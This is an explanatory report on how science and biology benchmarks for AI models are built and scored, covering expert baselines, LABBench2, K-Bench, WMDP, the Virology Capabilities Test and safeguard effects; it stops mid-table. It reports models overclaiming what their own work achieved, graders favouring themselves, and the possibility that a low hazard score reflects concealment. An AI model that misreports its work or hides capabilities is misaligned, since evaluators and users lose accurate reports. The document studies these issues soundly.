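Testers can reduce the problem of experts facing questions outside their subfield by matching questions to people. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes a test in which each virologist received questions chosen for their own areas of expertise. The virologists still averaged only 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of them when it was compared with each virologist on the questions that person had answered. This is much fairer than comparing a model's score on a whole test with the average of people who saw different parts of it.

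This still compares models with individuals working alone, whereas scientists can ask colleagues. If three specialists each have an independent 65% chance of being right, at least two will be right about 72% of the time. A laboratory that passed each question to the person who knew most about it could do even better. Wang and colleagues did not test any people on FrontierScience, but they suggest using the consensus of specialists in each exact area.

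Humanity's Last Exam has no measured expert baseline either. *ReThinker* puts human experts above 90%, but that is hard to reconcile with the exam's own audits, in which experts disputed about 15% of the public answers. No single person could approach 90% on an exam that covers category theory, Biblical Hebrew and hummingbird anatomy. A model that scores 60% answers more of the questions correctly than any individual could, but it may still answer questions about hummingbirds less well than an ornithologist.

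### Knowledge or reasoning?

A model can fail an expert question because it lacks a fact or because it cannot work out what follows from the facts it has. GPQA Diamond scores depend heavily on how much a model reasons before answering. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for an open-source version of the test, reports that GPT-5.1 scored 65.2% in a run that took about two minutes for all 198 questions. Vals AI measured 86.6% for the same model, with an average of 86 seconds per question. GPT-5.1 had the same stored knowledge both times, so most of the 21-point difference probably comes from reasoning.

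The benefit varies by subject. These are OpenAI's 2024 results for GPT-4o and for o1, which it trained to reason at length:

| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 92.8% |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% |
| Biology | 61.6% | 69.2% |

Physics questions gained the most, which makes sense because their answers often depend on a calculation. The biology figures fit the same pattern but come from only 19 questions.

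Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, tried to separate knowledge from reasoning. They had DeepSeek-R1 extract the individual facts from one model's written reasoning, then gave those facts to another model along with the question. Ordinary models that received the facts did at least 10% better than versions of themselves trained to reason but given no facts, so finding the right knowledge was a major obstacle.

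Models trained to reason also improved when given the facts, and then did better than ordinary models given the same facts. Facts taken from a reasoning model's work also helped the ordinary model it was trained from, even when the ordinary model already knew them. This suggests that the two abilities are connected, because reasoning seems to help a model recall what is relevant.

This method has a weakness, because choosing the relevant facts is part of the reasoning. Anyone told that children inherit mitochondrial DNA from their mothers already has most of the solution to the GPQA question about fathers. The experiment may therefore count some of the reasoning as knowledge.

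Li and colleagues also looked for questions that depend most on reasoning. Out of 15,567 questions from ten science benchmarks, they kept the 1,260 that o3-mini or o4-mini answered wrongly with little reasoning but correctly with a lot. GPT-5 scored 3 points higher at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest on the full collection, and 12 points higher on the selected questions. Some of the correct answers used to select questions will have been lucky guesses, but people who checked a sample attributed 90% of the original errors to insufficient reasoning.

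FrontierScience also tests a mixture of reasoning and knowledge. More reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score from 67.5% to 77.1% on the Olympiad set and from 18% to 25% on the Research set, but o3 scored slightly lower on the Research set at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one. Wang and colleagues read the responses and found faulty logic and calculation errors, as well as false facts and a poor grasp of niche concepts.

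## How do biology benchmarks test the work of a biologist?

Exam questions cover only a small part of what a biologist does. Biologists also search papers and databases, read figures, plan experiments and work out why experiments failed. The 19 multiple-choice biology questions in GPQA Diamond test none of this directly. Newer benchmarks use tasks from research, but these tasks are harder to mark because many have several good answers and some have no agreed answer.

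### From LAB-Bench to LABBench2

LAB-Bench (Language Agent Biology Benchmark) appeared in 2024 with eight types of practical task. Every question was multiple choice, with an option to decline to answer. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this format made grading easier and that the tasks suited the weaker models of the time. For example, LAB-Bench gave the model a figure as a separate image, whereas a biologist usually has to find the paper and then the right figure in it.

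Models have since scored nearly perfectly or passed the human baseline on several of the eight types, including molecular cloning, which means joining pieces of DNA so that cells will copy them. Laurent and colleagues repeat the original paper's caution about the human scores for cloning, so a model that beats those scores does not necessarily outperform experienced molecular biologists.

LAB-Bench is still in use. *EMBL AI LIBRARIAN* (2026) describes a literature search tool for AI agents that raised leading models' average LAB-Bench accuracy by up to 4.2 points. When the literature questions were rewritten as open-ended ones, GPT-5.4 scored about 8 points higher with the tool than with web search.

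LABBench2 keeps the eight types in a more realistic form and adds three:

| Work tested | LAB-Bench | LABBench2 | Tasks in LABBench2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact in a research paper | LitQA2 | LitQA3 | 168 |
| Finding a fact in a paper's supplementary files | SuppQA | SuppQA2 | 125 |
| Reading a figure | FigQA | FigQA2 | 303 |
| Reading a table | TableQA | TableQA2 | 300 |
| Looking up an entry in a database | DbQA | DbQA2 | 86 |
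| Finding the fault in a lab protocol | ProtocolQA | ProtocolQA2 | 125 |
| Working with DNA and protein sequences | SeqQA | SeqQA2 | 400 |
| Planning molecular cloning | CloningScenarios | CloningQA | 14 |
| Finding a fact in a patent | | PatentQA | 121 |
| Finding a fact in a clinical trial record | | TrialQA | 120 |
| Saying why a study is poor evidence for a claim | | SourceQualQA | 150 |

There are 1,912 tasks in total but only about 1,510 different questions, because each question about a figure or table appears in three versions.

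### Questions about papers and data

Contractors who had or were studying for PhDs in biology or a related field wrote most of the literature questions. They worked from papers they chose themselves or received from Laurent and colleagues. Each question had to be answerable only from its source, and no other source could contradict the answer. A question about a figure also had to be unanswerable from the paper's text. If the abstract stated the height of a bar in a chart, for instance, a model could answer a question about that height without looking at the chart.

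Other contractors and the company's own experts then reviewed each question over several rounds. They checked the answer against the source and, for questions that require a search, made sure the wording gave enough information to identify the right document.

Each figure question comes in three versions, which separate a model's ability to read a figure from its ability to find it. In the first, the model receives the figure as an image. In the second, it receives the whole paper as a PDF and has to locate the figure. In the third and hardest, it receives only the question and has to find the paper too. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly from the image, 65% from the PDF and 30% from the question alone. It loses 20 points by misreading the figure, another 15 by failing to locate it in the PDF, and another 35 by failing to find the paper. The real scores also fell at each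 step. Laurent and colleagues found that models read images of figures, and especially of tables, impressively well, but had great difficulty finding the right paper and using its figures.

SourceQualQA tests judgment with questions from 100 systematic reviews, in which experts collect the studies on a medical question and explain why they excluded some of them. The model is given the research question and an excluded study, and has to give the experts' reason for excluding it. One advantage is that these reasons come from real decisions. But a study can have several flaws, so a model may name a genuine one that the experts did not write down.

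For the database questions, Laurent and colleagues used a language model to find where the data in 1,000 recent biology papers came from or was deposited. They combined the most common databases with experts' suggestions to get a list of 43. The questions are about obscure entries, so that a model is unlikely to have learned the answers in training.

### Checking a DNA design by computation

SeqQA2's 400 tasks come from 20 question templates, each filled with 20 different sequences or sets of data. Templates make new questions easy to write, but the tasks test only 20 skills, so a model that lacks one of them can lose 5% of the score.

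Some of these tasks have many correct answers. One is designing primers for the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which makes many copies of a chosen stretch of DNA. Primers are short pieces of DNA that mark where copying starts, and PCR needs one at each end of the stretch. A grader that compared responses with a single reference pair would reject every other correct pair. Laurent and colleagues therefore wrote verifier functions, which are programs that check answers. For primers, the program simulates PCR with the pair the model proposed.

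A small example shows the logic. DNA has two strands that run in opposite directions, with A always opposite T and C always opposite G. The second primer has to face back towards the first, so it is the end of the stretch read backwards, with each letter replaced by its partner. Suppose the task is to copy a product that contains the middle segment, TTCGTACCGA, of this sequence:

AACCTG ATGGCA TTCGTACCGA GGCTAA CTTGAC

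A simplified verifier could work like this:

1. Search the sequence for the first primer.
2. Reverse the second primer, replace each letter with its partner, and search for the result further along.
3. If each search gives exactly one match, take everything from the start of the first match to the end of the second as the product.
4. Pass the answer if the product contains the middle segment.

| Proposed primers | Result of the simulation | Verdict |
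|---|---|---|
| ATGGCA and TTAGCC | A product of 22 letters that contains the segment | Pass |
| AACCTG and GTCAAG | A product of 34 letters that contains the segment | Pass |
| ATGGCA and GGCTAA | No product, because the converted second primer, TTAGCC, does not occur in the sequence | Fail |

Real primers are longer, usually around 20 letters. The two good answers both pass, even though they share no primer. The failed answer copies the end of the stretch without converting it, which a hurried reader could miss.

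The verifier above relies on a simulation that would accept two primers that stick to each other instead of to the target. *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter simulator that rejects such pairs, as well as primers that fold back on themselves.

BenchBench-Cloning comes from Benchling, a company that makes laboratory software. It has 50 tasks that require a complete cloning plan, taken from scientists' notebooks. LABBench2 has only 14 such tasks, so each is worth about 7 percentage points of the score for that group. In BenchBench-Cloning, the model receives a request and a stock of starting DNA, and writes a protocol in a special language with 42 operations, such as cutting and joining. A simulator runs the protocol and passes it only if it ends with a single product that has exactly the required sequence, regardless of the route taken.

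GPT-6 Astra did best, but only 27.0% of its attempts passed. It had ten attempts at each of the 50 tasks and solved 36 of them at least once. Of its 365 failed attempts, 246 failed first on primer design. The simulator reports only the first error that blocks a protocol, so we cannot tell from these counts whether the later steps would have worked.

Another 15 tasks require the model to decide what DNA an experiment needs. One experiment measures how ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins, behave after a stop signal, and it needs five DNA constructs. Eight models submitted a total of 39 sets, and 38 contained four correctly built constructs. None contained the fifth, a control that shows whether a ribosome continued past the signal or stopped and started again. Without this control, the experiment could not determine how the ribosomes behaved. A verifier can detect such an omission only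 if whoever wrote the verifier knew that the control was necessary.

Verifiers can also be too strict. Sivakumar and colleagues reviewed some rejected submissions for these 15 tasks by hand and changed 27 of 600 automatic results to a pass. In most of the 27, the design passed the automatic check once they rewrote the model's record of it without changing any values.

### Protocols with a planted error

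For each question in ProtocolQA2, an expert took an ordinary lab protocol and changed a detail, such as a temperature, so that the experiment would clearly fail. The expert then described the failure and asked what caused it. Most experts used published protocols, but some supplied their own, including unpublished ones.

PCR, for example, begins by heating the DNA to about 95 °C, which separates its strands. If an expert changed this to 55 °C, the strands would stay together and the reaction would make no product. The model would be told that there was no product and would have to identify the temperature as the cause.

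The prompt instructs the model to return only the most important error, because models tend to suggest several changes. A model that listed every doubtful step could include the right one by luck.

Planting the error gives the question a definite answer, which real laboratory failures often lack. However, a model that has memorized the published protocol could identify the altered number without understanding why it matters. The unpublished protocols reduce this risk.

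### Lower scores and the effect of tools

Laurent and colleagues compared the scores of leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, on the types of task that the two benchmarks share. Accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2, depending on the model and the type of task.

They attribute the drop to open answers and more realistic tasks. Part of the drop comes from removing lucky guesses. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest will score 62.5% on average with four options, but 50% without options. Most of the questions are also new, so the drop does not show how much harder each change made the test.

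Laurent and colleagues tested the models with and without web search and code execution. Search helped most with finding facts in papers, patents and trial records, and less with supplementary files, which come in many formats, including spreadsheets and images. Database questions remained among the hardest even with these tools, because a model has to find the right record among many with similar names and then understand how the database is organised.

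Tools also greatly improved work with sequences, probably because the models could run code, and narrowed the gaps between the models' scores. Models did about equally well whether the sequence was in the prompt or in a file. GPT-5.2 Pro seemed to do badly with files only because OpenAI's interface did not accept the file types. For cloning plans, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 with tools did better with files, presumably because the sequences often have 3,000 letters or more and a program can handle them without copying errors. All the models did very poorly when they had to fetch the sequence themselves.

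SeqQA2 scores also varied widely between skills. Models were worst at tasks that involve picking out an exact part of a long sequence, such as designing primers, and better at judging a sequence as a whole. The overall score is therefore a poor guide for a laboratory that needs primers.

### Tasks written by experts

Most LABBench2 questions isolate one step of a biologist's work. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues, June 2026), from OpenAI and Tacit Labs, introduced larger tasks that resemble requests to a colleague. The 173 scientists who wrote its 750 tasks all have PhDs and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. About half the tasks come with files, such as microscope images or tables of measurements.

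Such requests rarely have a single right answer, so the writers supplied a rubric for each task, with 25 criteria on average. In one task, the model receives data on which genes are active in different parts of a cervical tumour, and must identify the cell types and recommend one or two treatments. A response earns 10 points for stating that two of the four groups of cells are tumour cells, 10 for stating that no group consists of immune cells, and smaller amounts for suitable drug targets. It passes with at least 70% of the available points.

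The example also shows how hard it is to write a fair rubric. The request is for one or two treatments, and the rubric gives most credit for treatments aimed at two targets. But it also gives points for identifying three other targets, so a response that followed the request closely would lose those points. Liu and colleagues did have reviewers check that each rubric rewarded only what was requested.

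| LifeSciBench | Tasks passed | Average share of rubric points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 36.1% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.7% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.6% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.7% | 47.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 13.0% | 39.9% |

OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind, the company's model for the life sciences, passed 45.1% of tasks without files or links but 28.1% of tasks with them. This gap agrees with LABBench2's finding that models have trouble extracting evidence from documents. The model passed only 14.8% of tasks with numerical answers, although stricter marking may partly explain the low score.

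Expert writers can cover a wide range of work and explain what a good answer needs. In a separate review, 453 experts judged the tasks realistic in 98.3% of their ratings. But they only rated the tasks, so the review does not provide an expert baseline. OpenAI also has a conflict of interest, because it designed the benchmark to measure and improve GPT-Rosalind, the model that ranked first.

### Tasks recovered from real work

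Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) based the tasks in *BenchBench-Protocol* on changes that scientists had made in practice, to try to avoid the overly tidy problems that experts may imagine when they invent tasks. They compared published protocols with versions that scientists had adapted on Benchling's platform, and turned the differences into questions and rubrics. At least two scientists with PhDs reviewed each task, and the final set has 149 tasks from 96 protocols.

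Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the rubric points on average, and the other eight models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. These scores are average shares of points, so they should not be compared with the 36.1% of tasks that GPT-Rosalind passed on LifeSciBench. When Sivakumar and colleagues took the best of ten responses to each task, Claude Opus 5's score rose to 75.3%, but a scientist would have to recognise the best response to benefit.

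The grader was GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the nine models tested. On a sample of 20 tasks, Claude Opus 5 ranked first with either GPT-5.6 Terra or itself as the grader, so its first place does not depend on grading itself. But when Claude Opus 5 was the grader, its own score was 10.6 points higher, while the average for all nine models rose by 5.7 points.

The tasks are based on changes that scientists made in real laboratory work, but those changes may not have been the best ones, and the experiments may not have worked. The questions are reconstructions, as the scientists did not ask them at the time. Only 14 of the 149 tasks are mainly about adapting a procedure. In many more, the model must check a plan, interpret a result or explain a failure. Sivakumar and colleagues did not measure how well human experts would do, and they selected difficult tasks, so the scores do not apply to routine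 adjustments.

### Requests that users sent

In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) went further and used requests exactly as people had written them. Their company, K-Dense, runs an AI agent for scientists. They drew 200 of its sessions at random and kept each user's first message and any attached files. After they removed sessions that at least one model would not complete, 178 requests remained. A third were in the life sciences and another third in clinical work and health.

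These requests had no reference answers, so three language models graded each run from 0 to 10, with 8 meaning that a specialist would accept the work with minor edits. The graders read the response and opened the files the tested model had produced, to compare its claims with what it had done.

The most common fault was overclaiming, which the graders marked in 31.4% of their assessments. Overclaiming resembles a grounding failure in which the source is the model's own work. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 68% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But the graders often disagreed about which runs contained it. At least one grader marked it in 54.4% of runs, and all three marked it in only 12.9%.

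All nine models also scored higher for communication than for scientific accuracy, with averages of 7.33 and 6.22. A well-written response was therefore not good evidence of sound work. A grader that read only the final text might have missed this difference.

Which model came first depended on the grader:

| Grader | Score for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score for Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 6.40 |
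| Qwen3.8 Max | 8.20 | 8.29 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8.01 | 8.15 |

GPT-5.6 Sol has the higher average only because it graded its rival far more harshly than the other two graders did. No scientist graded the runs, so it is unknown whether a specialist would accept work that scored 8.

K-Bench reproduces the vague wording, missing details and mixed attachments of real requests better than requests written for a test. However, its requests all come from customers of one product, and removing those that a model refused makes the sample less typical. Brueckner and colleagues keep the requests private because they belong to users, so other researchers cannot test new models on them. The users had not separately agreed to the study, and K-Dense sent their messages and files to outside companies without removing identifying details.

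### Questions generated from recent papers

Language models can produce questions much faster than experts. *LG-Bench* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used one model to extract concepts from recent papers in journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*, and another to write multiple-choice questions about them. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 voted on each question, and four experts with PhDs checked questions against the papers. The benchmark has 10,200 questions, including 3,630 in biology.

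The large number of questions makes random error small, and using recent papers should reduce contamination. But GPT-5 already scores 91.0% and the much older GPT-4o 88.8%, so the benchmark is close to saturation. It also tests only what a model knows, and its multiple-choice format rewards lucky guesses.

Sun and colleagues try to get more from the answers by linking questions with related subjects. A model earns credit for a correct answer in proportion to how many of the linked questions it also gets right. The idea is that a model that understands protein synthesis should do well on most questions about it, while a model that has memorised scattered facts should not:

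coherence score = average of (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) × (weighted share of linked questions answered correctly)

The published scores suggest that the coherence score adds very little information beyond accuracy. If a model's errors were scattered at random, its coherence score would be roughly its accuracy squared. For GPT-5, 0.91 squared is 82.8%, and its coherence score is 83.1%. For the far weaker Llama 3 8B, the figures are 54.4% and 55.0%. One likely reason is that each question has links to 586 others on average, so its group is almost a cross-section of the whole benchmark.

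### Weighing evidence

Biologists also have to decide how strongly to believe a hypothesis when the evidence is incomplete. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces EDB-Bio, a benchmark for this skill with 96,000 hypotheses for training models and 6,000 for testing them. The hypotheses concern how drugs affect genes in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells depend on, and which genetic variants are linked to human traits.

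A typical hypothesis is that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in one type of cancer cell. The model receives up to 16 results from related experiments, such as the effect of a similar drug on the same gene, and outputs the probability that the hypothesis is true. The correct label comes from an experiment that tested the hypothesis directly and is withheld from the model.

Igoe and colleagues use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Half the hypotheses are true, and a program that always answered 50% would score 0.25.

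Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not do significantly better than that program, although they could often tell true hypotheses from false ones. Given one of each, Claude Opus 5 would assign the true one a higher probability about 75% of the time. A model can rank hypotheses well and still state the wrong probabilities. If it gave every true hypothesis 30% and every false one 10%, its ranking would be perfect, but its Brier score would be (0.7² + 0.1²) / 2 = 0.25.

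Igoe and colleagues call the models underconfident because the hypotheses turned out to be true more often than the models predicted. In this sense, a model that gives a true hypothesis a probability of 5% is underconfident, even though it is very confident that the hypothesis is false.

The scepticism may also be partly reasonable. Igoe and colleagues deliberately included equal numbers of true and false hypotheses, although the original data did not. If most hypotheses of a certain kind are false in ordinary research, a model is right to start from a low probability. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but made them worse at ranking hypotheses.

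The models also overreacted to individual results. Suppose a model raises its probability from 20% to 50% after seeing an experiment. Its odds have increased fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1. If results like this one justify only a twofold increase, the odds should be 1:2 and the probability 33%. All the models Igoe and colleagues tested changed their odds too much on average, so this finding does not depend on the models' starting probabilities.

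Igoe and colleagues improved results by fine-tuning an open model, Qwen3, on the benchmark with rewards for accurate probabilities. The best version reached a Brier score of 0.177. When they trained a version on two of the three fields and tested it on the third, its probabilities stayed reasonably calibrated, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. The calibration may have carried over only because half the hypotheses in every field are true.

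## Why do safety evaluators test knowledge of biology?

The skills that biology benchmarks test, such as working out why an experiment failed, could also help someone who wants to cause harm. Evaluators cannot safely let people try to make a biological weapon with a model's help, so AI companies and governments rely on indirect evidence, including written tests, to judge how much a model could help and which safeguards it needs.

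Anthropic, for example, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which it describes in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1:

- **CB-1:** the model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to produce and use a known kind of weapon with catastrophic effects.
- **CB-2:** the model could replace the few leading specialists whose expertise is needed to develop a new kind.

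If Anthropic thinks a model may have reached CB-1, it adds classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and block dangerous ones. It also controls who can get an exemption and protects the model's parameters against theft.

### WMDP

A public test of dangerous knowledge could teach people something dangerous. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this by asking about related knowledge, such as what someone would have to learn before the dangerous material. The first version has 4,157 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, and cost more than $200,000 to develop.

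At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Experts also flagged questions that seemed too sensitive to publish, and Li and colleagues removed them. Two more specialists then reviewed every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and lawyers helped check the collection against US export controls.

The screening removed 122 biology questions, which Li and colleagues used to check whether the public questions were a good proxy. Two open models had similar accuracy on the public and removed questions, both before and after Li and colleagues altered the models to make them forget hazardous material. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from only two small models and both sets of questions came from the same writing process.

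According to Li and colleagues, evaluators can learn more from a low WMDP score than from a high one. A model that lacks the related knowledge probably can't help much with a weapon, but a model that has it may still be unable to combine the facts into a workable plan. A low score is reassuring only if it reflects missing knowledge rather than concealment. WMDP's scoring helps here because the model can't refuse to answer. The program takes whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability, without waiting for a written answer.

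WMDP is also used to test unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a trained model. Li and colleagues' method cut one model's biology score from 76.3% to 30.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell by only about four points, but the method also removed knowledge of introductory virology, which a medical student would need.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

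WMDP mostly tests factual knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in 2025 by SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Specialists wrote and reviewed the questions, many of which include images. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that the test has 322 questions. Virologists averaged 22.1% on it, as mentioned earlier, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

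Each question has between 4 and 10 statements, and the model has to select every correct one and no others. A single mistake means no credit. If each statement can be true or false, a question with n statements has 2ⁿ possible answers, so a random guess succeeds with a probability of 1/2ⁿ:

| Format | Chance of a lucky guess |
|---|---|
| Four options, one correct | 25% |
| 4 statements | 6.3% |
| 6 statements | 1.6% |
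| 10 statements | 0.1% |

The format also gives less credit for partial knowledge. Someone who can rule out two of four options has a 50% chance of guessing the answer, while someone who is sure about only two of four statements has a 25% chance of guessing the other two correctly.

A drawback of all-or-nothing marking is that it makes scores look low and magnifies differences. If every question had six statements and errors were independent, the virologists' 22.1% would mean they judged about 78% of individual statements correctly, and o3's 43.8% would mean about 87%. The model would still be ahead, but its score, about twice the virologists', would overstate how much more it knew.

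Developers do not all use the same questions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out the 172 of 279 questions that require an image, so its scores cover 107 questions and are not comparable with scores on the full test.

### Novices with and without models

Testing a model alone does not show what a person could do with it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several leading models from 2025 with novices who had only the internet. The tasks were all done on a computer and came from eight benchmarks, including VCT and Humanity's Last Exam. The longest took up to 13 hours.

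Ten participants, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English and psychology, answered the written questions, alternating between having access to models and working without them. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned each of these 47 to one condition.

They report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, the odds of a correct answer with models divided by the odds without them. Accuracy itself rose by a smaller factor, roughly three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%.

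On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices with models beat the experts. These are the published figures for three tests in the select-every-correct-statement format:

| | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | not given | 25.3% | 32.5% |

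The comparison with experts is not quite fair, because the novices had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had only 15 to 30. The novices were also an unusual group, since some had experience evaluating models or writing prompts. Only ten people produced all the results in the table.

Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On LAB-Bench, for example, models alone scored 60.5%, while novices with models scored 42.2%. Much of the benefit in this study could therefore come from novices copying correct answers, although 83% of those with models tried to verify the models' answers. Humanity's Last Exam was an exception, since novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%.

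### When a refusal scores zero

On one benchmark, a long virology task, Zhang and colleagues also ran four models without a human, ten times each. They scored every refusal as 0, and two of the models refused most or all of the prompts, which lowered the average considerably.

Suppose four models could each score 60% by answering every question, but two of them refuse to answer any. The average for all four will be 30%, which understates their knowledge. Plain accuracy similarly gives no credit for an abstention, but a model abstains because it is unsure of the answer, whereas it may refuse because it recognises the subject as dangerous.

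Scoring refusals as 0 makes sense if the evaluator wants to know what a member of the public would get from one request. But it is a misleading measure of knowledge, which an attacker might still obtain by rewording the request or trying another model. Evaluators can avoid this problem by reporting refusals separately or testing a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse.

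Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing safeguards barely hinder misuse, because 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. This conclusion relies on automatic labels of the participants' written comments, and a participant who did not mention the subject counts as having had no difficulty. The labels also seem unreliable, since they record model refusals for 22% of participants in the internet-only condition, who were not supposed to be using models.

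### Do written tests predict practical ability?

A person can know what to do in a laboratory and still fail to do it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 novices in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that represent steps in laboratory work with viruses.

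The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). A panel of specialists and skilled forecasters had expected 27% and 12%, respectively.

Models may still have helped somewhat. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an unplanned analysis that combined the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling.

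The trial can't rule out a substantial benefit, because so few people finished. Even if models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

Both studies used models from mid-2025, so better models cannot explain why the computer-based study found a much larger effect. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark questions, written by experts in technical language, do not resemble what a novice would ask. Novices may also fail to notice a wrong answer. Models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences, a weakness that LABBench2 also found. Some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Participants may also have used the models poorly, as 40% of those given models never uploaded an image for analysis.

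The two results are compatible because written tests measure whether a model can supply knowledge, while the laboratory trial measured whether beginners could turn that knowledge into working experiments. A high VCT score is a good reason to investigate a model further, but it does not show that a novice could succeed with the model's help. The trial also does not show that later models are safe, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

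### How developers use the scores

Anthropic calls a VCT score notable if it matches the experts' average of 22.1%. Since o3 scored almost twice that in 2025, this mark no longer helps to distinguish leading models, even though they are far from a perfect score. Small differences between their scores mean little, as the results from an updated version of the test and the earlier one show:

| VCT score | Updated version | Earlier version |
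|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% | 56% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55% | 59% |

Mythos 5 scores higher than Opus 5 on one version of the test and lower on the other, but Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful. It also plans to drop another automated biology test because it doubts that designs that pass the test would work in reality.

Anthropic describes its automated tests as necessary but not sufficient for judging the risk, so it also has experts try to plan harmful scenarios with the model. The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2 out of 4, which indicates that it saved them meaningful time. They reported that the model produced overoptimistic plans and gave numbers that turned out to be guesses. It almost never invented citations but sometimes misrepresented what a paper had found, much like the models with web search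 in HalluHard. Users who knew the subject were more likely to catch its errors.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, though it acknowledges that it cannot be sure, and concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. In November, it concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with that decision but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have changed it. The system card he quotes reports that no team using a model had scored more than 3 out of 10 for the feasibility of its plan. But graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Without a threshold fixed in advance, readers cannot tell how far such numbers would have to rise for Anthropic to change its decision.

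### Which model produced the score?

Safeguards can change published biology scores. Anthropic found that refusals lowered results on the tests it uses for CB-1, including VCT, so it took several of the Mythos 5.1 scores from an earlier, helpful-only version. (This contradicts the system card's summary, according to which all the evaluations used the final version.) The helpful-only scores are therefore better evidence of what the model knows than of what a customer would receive, although even that version occasionally refused.

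Tests of the public product may not measure what the underlying model knows, because safeguards can block or replace its answers. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. When Fable was released in June 2026, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered requests that Fable's classifiers flagged. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the share on a biology benchmark could be much higher. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers ran into refusals and substituted answers. Anthropic's coding tool recorded each substitution in a separate log entry, which a tester could easily overlook.

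If a model would score 70% on a biology test and its substitute would score 50%, flagging 40% of the questions and sending them to the substitute would produce a published score of 62%, which doesn't measure either model alone. This assumes that the flagged questions are of typical difficulty.

Scores can also change when only the classifiers change. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August. According to Anthropic, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5. Running VCT on the public version of Fable 5 at that time would therefore have measured mainly Opus 5.

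Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that these newest releases are also a single model, and that only approved organisations can use the less restricted Mythos. A biology score for either is hard to interpret unless the tester states which version answered, how many questions it refused and how many another model answered in its place.

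## How reliably can free-text answers be graded?

A free-text answer shows more of what a model would tell a user than a choice from a list, but it is harder to mark. Benchmark makers can choose between these methods, listed from the most restricted answers to the most open:

| Method | What it can mark | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
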